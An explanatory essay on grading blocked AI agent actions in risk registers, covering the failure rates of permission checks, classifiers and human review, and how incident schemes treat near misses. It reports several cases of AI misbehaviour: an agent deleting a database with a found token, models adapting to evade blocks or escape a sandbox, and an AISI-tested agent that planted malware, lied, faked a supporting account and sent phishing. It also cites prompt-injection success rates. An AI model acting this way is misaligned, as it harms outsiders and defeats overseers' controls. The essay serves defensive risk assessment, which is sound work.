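Read-only access lets an agent look at records but not change them. It is a blocking safeguard against deletion, but it can fail even when the agent's own account has no power to delete anything. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a token it had found in an unrelated file. Read-only access may therefore make a deletion far less likely, but the severity stays catastrophic. Read-only access lowers neither the severity nor the likelihood of a leak of customer records, because an agent can leak whatever it can read. A rater who thinks of a read-only agent as harmless will probably underrate the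 leak.

A rate limit can properly lower both likelihood and severity. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a second without a limit and one a second with it. The agent reaches a locked customer database and starts guessing the six-digit code, which has a million possible values. Staff notice and stop the guessing after an hour. If the agent gets in before then, it copies one record per request for an hour before anyone intervenes.

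| | No limit | Limit works |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses in an hour | 360,000 | 3,600 |
| Chance of getting in | 36% | 0.36% |
| Records copied if it gets in | 360,000 | 3,600 |
| Expected records copied per attempt | 129,600 | 13 |

The limit makes a break-in a hundred times less likely by slowing the guessing, and a hundred times less severe by slowing the copying. Together these reduce the expected loss by a factor of 10,000. The averaging error also produced a second factor, but from a check that did only one thing. Here the limit slows the agent at two separate steps, and each step accounts for one of the reductions.

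The limit can still fail, and a failure removes both reductions at once. If it is switched off in one attempt out of a hundred, those attempts contribute 0.01 × 129,600 = 1,296 expected records, while the attempts where it works contribute about 13. The real reduction is therefore about a hundredfold. A rater who lowered both severity and likelihood and entered only the case where the limit works would describe that case correctly but leave out 99% of the risk.

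## How likely the block was to fail

When a rater counts the permission check only toward likelihood, the grade depends on the check's failure rate, p, which the running example assumed to be 0.001. A company with a real check has to find this figure, and it can't get it from the most convenient source, its log of blocked actions.

### What the log leaves out

Suppose the log lists 40 blocked delete commands. The check stopped all of them if the agent issued 40, but missed one in five if the agent issued 50. The log would be the same in both cases because it records only blocked commands. The company would soon notice if a database had been deleted, but it might never notice if one had been copied.

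Frequent denials can also make a check look more effective than it is. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier, a separate AI model, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer where about 10% of sessions included a denial, and treats this as "evidence the classifier is doing real work". But classifiers block harmless actions too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 actions by the company's own staff. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one denial, so the customer could have seen the same share of sessions with denials even if its agents had never tried anything dangerous.

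OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. A second agent approves or denies any action that would leave the sandbox, the restricted area where the first agent works. In an example from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. Any dangerous actions it missed would be among the 713.

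Measuring p requires running known dangerous actions through the check and counting how many get through. Ordinary traffic contains too few of them, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic ones. Anthropic collected real ones but got only 52, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it. The 52 came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangers that nobody recognised, which may well be the ones a classifier is most likely to miss.

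### No failures in 300 tests

A test with no failures doesn't mean that p is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, gives a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients had a complication, we can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/n.

This "rule of three" follows from the chance that every trial succeeds. If each of n trials fails independently with probability p, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is close to 3/n.

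Suppose the company fires 300 delete commands at a copy of its permission check, and the check blocks them all. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 3/300 = 1%. With ten attempts a year, the company could still lose its database 0.1 times a year, which is "possible" on the illustrative bands. A possible catastrophe scores 15, which is extreme, compared with 10 in the running example. Lowering the likelihood to "unlikely" would take about 600 clean tests, and supporting the assumed 0.001 would take 3,000. If the check compares commands with a list, a script could run 3,000 tests in an afternoon. The log can also help, since someone would notice a missing database. If it shows 40 blocked deletions and the database is intact, those count as 40 clean trials, but they only bring the bound down to 7.5%.

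The bound is cautious, and a check with no failures in 300 tests may have a true failure rate far below 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds gives an even more cautious estimate. A risk register that uses the bound for every safeguard will therefore overstate the total risk.

The rule also assumes independent trials, but some published tests run the same scenario several times. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that three Claude models running in auto mode each faced 720 attacks, and none succeeded. The attacks were prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, wrote 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times. If all 720 runs count as separate trials, the bound is 0.4%. If repeating a scenario reveals nothing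 new, the bound is 3/72, or about 4%. The right bound is probably in between. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a similar result for browser agents, with no successes in 129 scenarios, which gives a bound of about 2%.

### When the agent tries again

An agent that meets a block may try again, and each try is another chance for the check to fail. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n gets through is

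1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a check fails with probability p = 0.01 on each of n = 50 independent attempts, the chance that it fails at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A check that fails one time in a hundred therefore gives poor protection against an agent that tries 50 times.

An agent's retries may be much less dangerous than the formula suggests, or more dangerous. A check that looks up commands in a list always gives the same answer to the same command, so 50 identical attempts carry no more risk than one. But Claude Code and Codex both tell the agent why they refused an action, so that it can find a safer way. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex finds an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases. The same feedback could also help an agent that still pursues its original goal to get around the block. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the report it published with the model,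 describes an early version that, when blocked, studied what had triggered the block and adapted its next attempt. Such attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions made up less than 0.01% of the activity that Anthropic monitored.

A human reviewer's chance of blocking a dangerous command can also change between attempts. In a study that Anthropic describes in its article on the new default, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

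Prompt injection tests provide the best data on repeated attempts, although in these tests an attacker does the retrying. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes trying five malicious tasks 25 times each on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent. Figures for newer Claude models come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from VentureBeat, and from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

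| Model | Source | Success in one attempt | Success in repeated attempts | Forecast if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI | 57% | 80% in 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Nearly 100% |
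| Claude Opus 5 | Schneier on Security | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

Every measured rate is below the forecast, probably because the single-attempt rate averages over easy and hard attacks. Easy attacks succeed within a few tries, while hard ones may keep failing however many times the attacker tries. The formula therefore tends to overstate the risk when one kind of attempt recurs. Repetition still raises the risk considerably, and Opus 4.5 went from failing about one time in 20 to failing more than half the time.

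Developers limit the number of tries because a block is more likely to fail at least once over repeated tries. Claude Code hands control back to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If tries are independent and the block has a 1% chance of failing on each, the chance of at least one failure is 3% over three tries and 18% over 20. With a classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions, the chance is 43% over three tries.

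Retries also affect how a company counts f. If the agent makes five tries in each of ten sessions a year, the rater can use 50 tries with the failure rate per try, or ten sessions with the failure rate per session. Using ten sessions with the rate per try would understate the risk about fivefold.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

A company that adds a second check might multiply the two failure rates. Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, but only if they fail independently. If the second check misses half of what the first one misses, together they miss 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. The calculation needs the second check's failure rate on the actions that got past the first. The process industries insist on independent layers of protection for the same reason.

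In Anthropic's study of human reviewers, an outside vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one ordinary permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and the dangerous command never ran. They blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and testers blocked only six of the 116 it missed.

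If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. A tester reviewing everything that auto mode approved would have caught only 6. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been careless, although Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use.

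An agent and its classifier can also make the same mistakes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might write "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and both the agent and the classifier might take this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tries to keep their judgements independent by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.

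The agent's own model is often the first layer, because it may ignore a malicious instruction before any command reaches a check. In Anthropic's published results for browser agents, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards added and 1.4% with improved ones. The old safeguards therefore let through about 95% of the attacks that succeeded against the model alone, and the improved ones about 18%. Each rate is based on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the drop from 8.0% to 7.6% could be noise.

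In the running example, the right p for a check like this is 18%, not 1.4%, because f counts the commands that the agent issues and so already reflects any bad instructions that the model ignored. Using 1.4% would count the model's resistance twice, in both f and p, and make the risk look about 12 times too small without changing the severity rating.

The 720 failed attacks are also weak evidence about the classifier. Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against the same models 0.09% of the time on average, so fewer than one success would be expected in 720 attempts. The result is good news about the models, but it left the classifier with almost nothing to stop.

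### Published miss rates

There are several direct published measurements of how often safeguards for coding agents let a dangerous action through. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent group's tests of auto mode on requests that left it unclear what the agent was allowed to touch. The other figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the products. Overeager actions are those where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

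| Safeguard | Test set | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions at Anthropic | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | 12%, then 7% after fixes |
| Auto mode | 142 unsafe actions from 128 ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |
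| Human approval prompts | The same 1,053 dangerous commands | 86% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | MonitoringBench (Hard), counting a catch if the reviewer would reject any action in the sequence | 3.9% |

Reported miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, and they say their 81% reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Part of the gap arises because auto mode sends only some kinds of action to its classifier. In their test, the classifier saw 91 of the 142 unsafe actions and missed 70% of those. Both the 70% and the 81% are useful, but a company that wants to know how well auto mode protects it needs the 81%, which also counts the unsafe actions the classifier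 never saw.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. Nine misses out of 52 would give Anthropic's 17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues give an interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. They resampled whole prompts to calculate it because actions within one session depend on each other.

New attacks can change the figure even more. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81%. A low miss rate against last year's attacks may therefore be out of date. Miss rates can also improve, as they did after Apollo's tests, even on the part of Apollo's set that Anthropic had never seen. Apollo built its attacks to find weak points, so Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

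The averages also combine different outcomes. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, and some succeeded far more often than others. To rate the blocked deletion, the rater therefore needs a miss rate for deletions. Auto-review's 0.7% covers attacks that run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. Trębacz and colleagues report in a footnote that the miss rate rose to 9.8% when they included other categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering. They add that the reviewer mostly allowed these cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

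Comparing two products is even harder because each developer uses its own tests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) partly avoids this problem by changing only the approval step for most of the systems it compares, so those systems all evaluate the same commands.

The rater doesn't need a precise miss rate to use the grid. With ten delete commands a year, any miss rate between 5% and 50% would mean 0.5 to 5 deletions a year, which is "likely" and gives a score of 20, or "extreme". Most of the published rates are in that range. If the company's permission check were a classifier like these, the score of 10 in the running example would be hard to justify, even though the rater had credited the check only once.

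### Held by design or by luck

These rates apply only if a safeguard stopped the agent. Sometimes a command fails for an unrelated reason, such as a server outage, and a log may record this much as it would record a block. Event Risk Classification, the aviation method, gives no credit for pure luck. To apply that rule to an agent, a rater can ask whether somebody put the obstacle there to stop this kind of action, and whether it would stop the same command tomorrow.

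Fixed limits pass this test most easily. According to OpenAI's product documentation page *Auto-review*, turning on the feature changes only who rules on requests to go beyond the agent's limits. It does not add to the folders the agent may change or enable network access. A command that hits a limit fails regardless of the reviewer's decision. A denial by the reviewer is also a block by design, but it depends on a model's judgement, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems to provide "deterministic guarantees". The rater should record whether a fixed limit or the reviewer stopped the agent, because the miss rates above apply only to the reviewer.

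Some safeguards are less certain to work than they sound. Anthropic designed the auto mode classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party, even when the user asks for them, so the user has to leave auto mode to take them. This rule stops the classifier from approving such an action because it wrongly thinks the user consented, but the classifier can still fail to recognise the action.

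The system card for Opus 5 includes a less clear case. An early version of the model tried to reach the web from a sandbox with restricted access, using a method similar to one that another model had exploited in some training environments. The attempt failed because this sandbox didn't have the same weakness. The block held by design if engineers had removed the weakness and tested for it, but if this sandbox just happened to be built differently, the next one might not hold, and the rater has no basis for a low p.

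A block that depends on luck also has a probability of failing, usually a high one. Suppose the company's agent finds a stray access token, as the agent at PocketOS did, and the deletion fails only because the token expired the day before. If such tokens are valid for 50 weeks of the year, p is 50/52, or about 0.96. Ten attempts a year would delete the database about 9.6 times on average, so the event scores 25, the same as if the company had no check.

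## Blocked agent actions in AI incident schemes

A company that knows roughly how often its permission check fails has most of what it needs to grade the blocked deletion. It may still have nowhere to record the grade, because AI incident schemes mostly focus on harm and a blocked action causes none. For each scheme, it helps to ask which outcome the severity rating describes, whether there is a likelihood axis, and where a successful block affects the result.

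### Severity as harm done

The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores events from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The scale and its ten types of harm, which include physical harm and financial loss, build on a taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The MIT team added quantifiable criteria to make the scoring more objective. Because the scores describe impact, the blocked deletion would get a 1 whether the permission check was working perfectly or about to break. The tracker doesn't need a likelihood axis because it covers events that have already happened.

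A blocked action probably wouldn't reach an incident tracker. Ezell and colleagues note that existing reporting relies largely on public information, and a blocked action normally stays in the company's own log.

The OECD's definitions classify a blocked event as a "hazard" but do not grade hazards. The OECD's public monitor applies the label broadly. Its entry *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* covers research in which a security company argues that firms are adopting agents faster than they can govern them. Nothing had happened, but the monitor labels the entry a hazard because harm could plausibly follow. The OECD asks readers not to treat these AI-written labels as its official view. Even so, an agent's blocked attempt to delete a real customer database would fit the same label as this general warning.

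The law usually requires reporting only when harm has occurred. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined the EU AI Act and SB 53, a California law on the most capable AI models, as both stood in April 2026. All four kinds of "serious incident" in the EU Act require that harm has occurred, with a partial exception for infringements of fundamental rights. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Gomez and colleagues found one case where SB 53 does not require confirmed harm, when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls. They found no binding AI framework that requires anyone to report near misses.

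Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* is closer to what a company would use day to day. It has four levels:

- P0: the agent has caused harm or is causing it. The team responds within an hour.
- P1: the agent got past a policy and could do harm if unchecked. The team has four hours.
- P2: the agent behaved oddly, with no confirmed harm. The team has 24 hours.
- P3: someone found a configuration problem that affects no users. The team has a week.

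The scheme has no likelihood axis, and none of its levels describes an action that a control stopped. The closest is P2, whose examples include unexpected tool calls. P1 includes potential harm, but only after a control has failed. The workflow's incident review template has fields for severity and impact and a heading for what went well, but no field for what could have happened. Microsoft's incident categories appear beside codes from OWASP, a software security non-profit, but these codes identify the kind of failure, not its severity.

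AI laboratories also compare incidents by severity. Claude models reached the open internet four times during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic then searched its other transcripts and found no further cases "of similar or worse severity". An outsider can't tell from that phrase whether a break-in that somebody stopped would rank below one that succeeded.

### A separate question for near misses

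Gomez and colleagues also designed their own scheme, which handles blocked events best. Its eight criteria, drawn partly from aviation, finance and public health, sort each event into "escalate", "alert" or "discard". The severity criterion measures harm that has occurred, and only the top two of its five levels pass. An event with less harm can still go on to a separate near-miss criterion, which tests whether a closely averted incident revealed a failure that could affect other systems or countries.

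One of the ten incidents used to test the criteria involved an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm scored 2 to 3, but it could have been 4 to 5 if an attacker had exploited the hole. The incident met the near-miss criterion, which resulted in an alert.

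The safeguard would count once when assessors classify the blocked deletion. Although no harm occurred, the classification would still depend on whether the company averted the deletion "closely". The event would probably be an alert if only an expired token had stopped the deletion, and might be a discard if a reliable check had. One weakness is that a near miss can't rank above an alert unless it also meets another criterion, such as loss of control over the model. The scheme was also tested on only ten incidents, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged them differently.

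| Scheme | Outcome that sets severity | Likelihood axis | Effect of a successful block |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT tracker | Harm done | No | Lowest score |
| OECD definitions | None, only a label | No | "Hazard" instead of "incident" |
| EU AI Act | Harm done, in most cases | No | Usually nothing to report |
| Microsoft | Harm done, or potential harm after a bypass | No | No level of its own; nearest is P2 |
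| Gomez and colleagues | Harm done, with a separate near-miss test | No | Alert or discard |

None of these schemes counts a safeguard twice, because that requires separate ratings for severity and likelihood. Most of them ignore blocked events or give them the lowest rating, which is a different fault. A company that relies on such a scheme will have few records of what its agents tried to do, but it may at least notice the gap. Double counting starts when someone copies a severity score from one of these schemes into a risk matrix. If a risk register uses the tracker's severity score of 1 for the blocked deletion, and a manager rates the likelihood as "unlikely" because the check rarely fails, the register shows a risk score of 2.

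The two problems also need different fixes. An incident scheme that ignores blocked events needs a way to include them, such as a near-miss criterion. To stop raters from counting a safeguard twice, a risk matrix needs a rule specifying which outcome its severity column describes. Without that rule, adding near misses to the matrix would produce more double-counted entries.

### A malicious change that a maintainer refused

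In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found agents attacking strangers on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

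The worst sequence began when the agent mistakenly linked a programmer to its target. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent found a web domain in its test machine's records that also appeared in the programmer's email address. The programmer ran myNetwork, an open-source network scanner on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent concluded that infecting myNetwork would get it into the target, so it opened a pull request, a proposed code change, containing hidden malware.

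Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malware and posted a warning. Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student* reports that the agent denied everything, then created a second account in the name of a German engineer, Lena Brandt, to vouch for the code. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly, but he checked his conclusion with a chatbot and stood by it. The maintainer eventually rejected the change "for security reasons". According to AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, the agent had planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after its own so that the comment would look independent.

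The agent tried other ways to reach the same goal, including phishing emails and a hidden instruction meant for the maintainer's coding agent. AISI found out on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although the diagram Willison reproduces shows that the agent briefly had access to a stranger's sandbox while that person was testing the code. GitHub and AISI removed what the agent had left behind.

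The existing schemes would probably not classify this case the same way. The AI Incident Database lists it as an incident (*Incident 1633*, 2026), and a score based on impact would put it at or near the bottom of the MIT scale. Under the OECD's definitions it looks like a hazard, unless access to somebody's sandbox counts as harm to property. Microsoft's levels depend on whether the agent broke a policy, and AISI says it had not specifically told the agent to avoid social engineering, so the case could be P1 or only P2. AISI assessed each action by its potential to cause harm, which is the right basis for severity.

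### Whether an outsider's refusal counts

The maintainer's refusal kept the malicious code from reaching everyone who installs myNetwork. If the question is how close the harm came, the refusal has to count, just as an airline's event grade would credit the other aircraft's crew for swerving. It also passes the test for a block by design, because maintainers review pull requests partly to keep bad code out and will continue to do so.

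Demir's warning doesn't pass this test. He had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships that summer and was looking for projects to improve his portfolio. Maintainers can't count on a student with spare time to flag the next malicious pull request. Nobody can say whether the maintainer would have spotted the malware alone, so the review deserves less credit than its success suggests.

A stronger reason for caution is that AISI had no control over this safeguard. It hadn't chosen or tested the maintainer, or told him that he was part of an experiment. An analyst using layer of protection analysis wouldn't credit a safeguard that nobody on the site inspects. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". If a laboratory counted the vigilance of the people its agent attacked as one of its own controls, it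 would have less reason to build controls itself.

These two positions concern different questions, so a record can accommodate both by naming the owner of each safeguard. The rater counts every real safeguard when estimating the chance of harm, but only the laboratory's own when judging its containment. In July, AISI had no safeguard between the agent and the maintainer. Its monitoring could shorten an attack, but AISI wasn't watching the runs as they happened.

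An agent can also try to change an outsider's refusal. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Gomez and colleagues' ten incidents include what appears to be the same event, which they graded as an alert. A tired volunteer may give in to a second attempt, unlike a permission check, which compares each attempt with the same list.

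### A record with separate fields

The remedy for both faults is a record with a separate field for each thing a rater might otherwise combine. The table shows this record for the blocked deletion, using the figures from the running example, and for the July pull request.

Most of the numbers for July are assumptions. Suppose 400 people install the infected version and each spends $2,500 on cleaning up, a total loss of $1 million. Suppose also that a laboratory ran tests like these once a quarter under the same conditions, that each round produced one such attack, and that a maintainer under this sort of pressure would accept the code one time in four. Suppose the time outsiders lost was worth $4,000.

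| Field | Blocked deletion | July pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 4 |
| Actual outcome | Error message, $1,000 of an engineer's time | No harm found, $4,000 of outsiders' time |
| Credible outcome if the block had failed | Loss of the customer database, $10 million | Malware on 400 users' computers, $1 million |
| Remaining safeguards | Permission check (the company's) | Maintainer's review (an outsider's) |
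| Chance of their failing | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Severity, from the credible outcome | Catastrophic (5) | Major (4) |
| Likelihood, from attempts × chance of failing | 0.01 a year, unlikely (2) | 1 a year, likely (4) |
| Score | 10, high | 16, extreme |

The actual outcome does not affect the score. If a rater had based the severity of the July attack on that outcome, the score would have been 1 × 4 = 4, which is moderate.

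The credible outcome is the most uncertain entry. Reuters compares supply-chain attacks like this one with NotPetya, which paralysed institutions across Ukraine in 2017, and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Either would be catastrophic, but a small network scanner probably reaches far fewer machines, so a rater asked for the most credible outcome should choose something milder. The score is less sensitive to the chance of failure. With four attempts a year, any chance above about one in eight keeps the score at 16, and one in ten lowers it to 12.

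The grade also applies only to the conditions in July. AISI has since announced tighter network controls and live monitoring, and Constantin reports that newer models began the same attack far less often in Anthropic's replays. Added safeguards and fewer attempts are not reasons to change the severity.

Most of this information already exists. In its workflow, Microsoft tells teams to keep the audit log, the policy decisions with the rules that matched, and any approval decisions. These records are enough to identify which safeguard stopped an action. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers also keep information about the tools an agent uses, which helps show what a command could have reached. Only the credible outcome requires a judgement that nobody makes now.

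### The deletion check

A reviewer can check for double counting by removing the blocking safeguard from the record and grading the event again as though the safeguard had never existed. The likelihood may change, but the severity should not.

For the blocked deletion, removing the permission check raises the likelihood from 0.01 to 10 a year. The severity stays catastrophic, and the score rises from 10 to 25. For the July attack, removing the maintainer's review raises the likelihood from one to four a year. Both are "likely", so the score stays at 16. This is legitimate, because a safeguard that fails one time in four makes little difference on a grid with tenfold bands.

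Suppose the rater had entered "negligible" for the deletion because it produced only an error message. Without the permission check, the company would have lost its database, so the severity rises from 1 to 5 and the record fails the test. It fails whether or not the rater also lowered the likelihood, so the test catches the harmless-outcome mistake as well as double counting. It also catches the averaging error, because the average cost of an attempt is $10,999 with the permission check and $10 million without it.

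The test would miss a permission check credited twice on the likelihood axis, because that error doesn't change the severity. A stricter version also measures how much the likelihood rises. With one blocking safeguard, it should rise by a factor of exactly 1/p, which is 1,000 for the permission check. If it rises a millionfold, the rater has counted the check twice. This comparison needs the yearly figures because the bands are too coarse to show the difference.

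The check also doesn't show whether the rater chose the right credible outcome. If the rater mistakenly thinks the company could rebuild the database in a day, the severity will be equally wrong with and without the safeguard.

Safeguards that limit harm, such as backups, still need their two entries, and deleting one of these safeguards from the record should make the loss larger. The record therefore has to state whether each safeguard blocked or limited the harm, and the check applies only to those that blocked it.

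The check works best if the rater doesn't do it alone, because someone who has already judged the deletion trivial may do so again. Software could hide the safeguard fields from whoever chooses the severity and show only the command, its target and what the agent's credentials allowed. That would also help in a large organisation where one person enters the impact and another the likelihood.

### The nuclear scale and plain expected loss

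Since 1990, the nuclear industry has graded events, including those that only weaken safeguards, from 0 to 7 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). The scale rates an event separately for harm to people and the environment, for loss of control over radioactive material inside a plant, and for damage to "defence in depth", the layers of protection that prevent accidents. The highest of these ratings is the event's level, so an event can get a serious grade without causing harm. A 1989 fire at the Vandellós plant in Spain released no radiation but is rated level 3 because it disabled safety systems.

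For defence in depth, the rating depends on the worst consequences the material could have had and how many independent layers remained. In the version for events such as lost radiation sources, an event with a worst case of level 5 to 7 is rated level 0 if more than three layers remained, level 1 if three did, level 2 if two did, and level 3 if one or none did. If the worst case was level 3 or 4, each rating is one level lower, with a minimum of 0. Weakened safeguards alone cannot put an event above level 3.

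This arrangement counts a safeguard only once, because the layers that held don't reduce the worst case. An AI company could adopt it by treating a catastrophic credible outcome like the top group, a major or moderate one like the middle group, and a negligible one as level 0. The next table applies this to the two events above and two others. One is a deletion that failed only because a stray access token had expired. The other is a refused command to delete a temporary file. The agent issues that command 200 times a year, and the deletion would cost $100 to fix. The expected loss excludes the small cost of blocked attempts.

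| Event | Record's score | INES-style level | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion stopped by an expired token | 25, extreme | 3 | $96 million |
| July pull request | 16, extreme | 2 | $1 million |
| Deletion stopped by the permission check | 10, high | 3 | $100,000 |
| Refused deletion of a temporary file | 3, low | 0 | $20 |

The record and the expected loss put the four events in the same order, but the INES-style level doesn't, because it counts layers regardless of how reliable each one is. An expired token counts as no layer and a permission check counts as one. The event is at level 3 in both cases, although the expected losses differ by a factor of nearly a thousand. The July attack ranks below the blocked deletion because its credible outcome is smaller, and its weak safeguard and frequency don't offset that.

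The INES approach works better when nobody knows how often an attack will happen or how often a safeguard will fail. If the July attack would happen once a year instead of four times, and a maintainer would accept the code one time in ten, the expected loss falls from $1 million to $100,000 and the record's score falls from 16 to 12. The INES-style level stays at 2 in both cases. For a new kind of agent, with no history of attempts and no tests of its safeguards, counting layers may be the most honest option.

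Expected loss is the best measure for deciding how much to spend on a safeguard, but a single dollar figure doesn't show how the analyst arrived at it. A figure of $4,000 a year for the July attack would look reasonable unless the reader could see that the analyst had multiplied the frequency of accepted malware by the cost of refused malware. The record shows both outcomes, so it is safer to add the expected loss as the record's last line than to replace the record with it.

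### Would every block be a catastrophe?

One objection to grading by credible outcome is that agents are blocked often. If each blocked action is graded as the disaster it might have caused, the register fills with top-severity entries and people stop reading it.

This complaint would be fair against a scheme with only a severity scale. If Microsoft's workflow graded blocked actions by their credible outcome and changed nothing else, every refused attempt to delete a customer database would be P0, and the team would have to respond within an hour and shut the agent down. INES avoids this with its ceiling of level 3, and Gomez and colleagues avoid it by giving most near misses an alert instead of an escalation. A scheme without a likelihood axis needs a limit of this kind.

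A likelihood axis makes the problem much smaller. The blocked deletion is catastrophic in severity but scores only 10. Many other blocked actions are less severe. A refused command to delete a temporary file could only have deleted that file. When a classifier blocks a harmless command by mistake, the credible outcome without the block is that the command runs.

The number of blocks matters less than it seems, because a company can grade similar ones together. Suppose its agents meet 1,000 blocks in a month, all from a check that fails once in a thousand attempts:

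- 900 are attempts to write to folders outside the project, where a mistake would cost $100. About 11 a year would get through, which is negligible and almost certain, and scores 5.
- 92 are requests to unapproved websites by agents with no access to sensitive data. About one a year would get through, which is negligible and likely, and scores 4.
- 8 are commands to delete the customer database. About 0.1 a year would get through, which is catastrophic and possible, and scores 15.

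That makes three records, one of them graded extreme. The grade seems right for agents that try to delete the customer database twice a week, even though the check has stopped every attempt.

Grouping by target also leaves less to the rater's judgement. The company can decide in advance how bad it would be to lose each database or folder, much as raters in the European aviation scheme look up the size of the aircraft. The rater then only has to identify the command's target. The list has to cover what the agent's credentials can reach, rather than where the agent was supposed to be working. The PocketOS agent had a task in a staging environment, so a list that rated commands by assigned environment and treated staging as negligible would have put a blocked version of that deletion at the bottom of the register.
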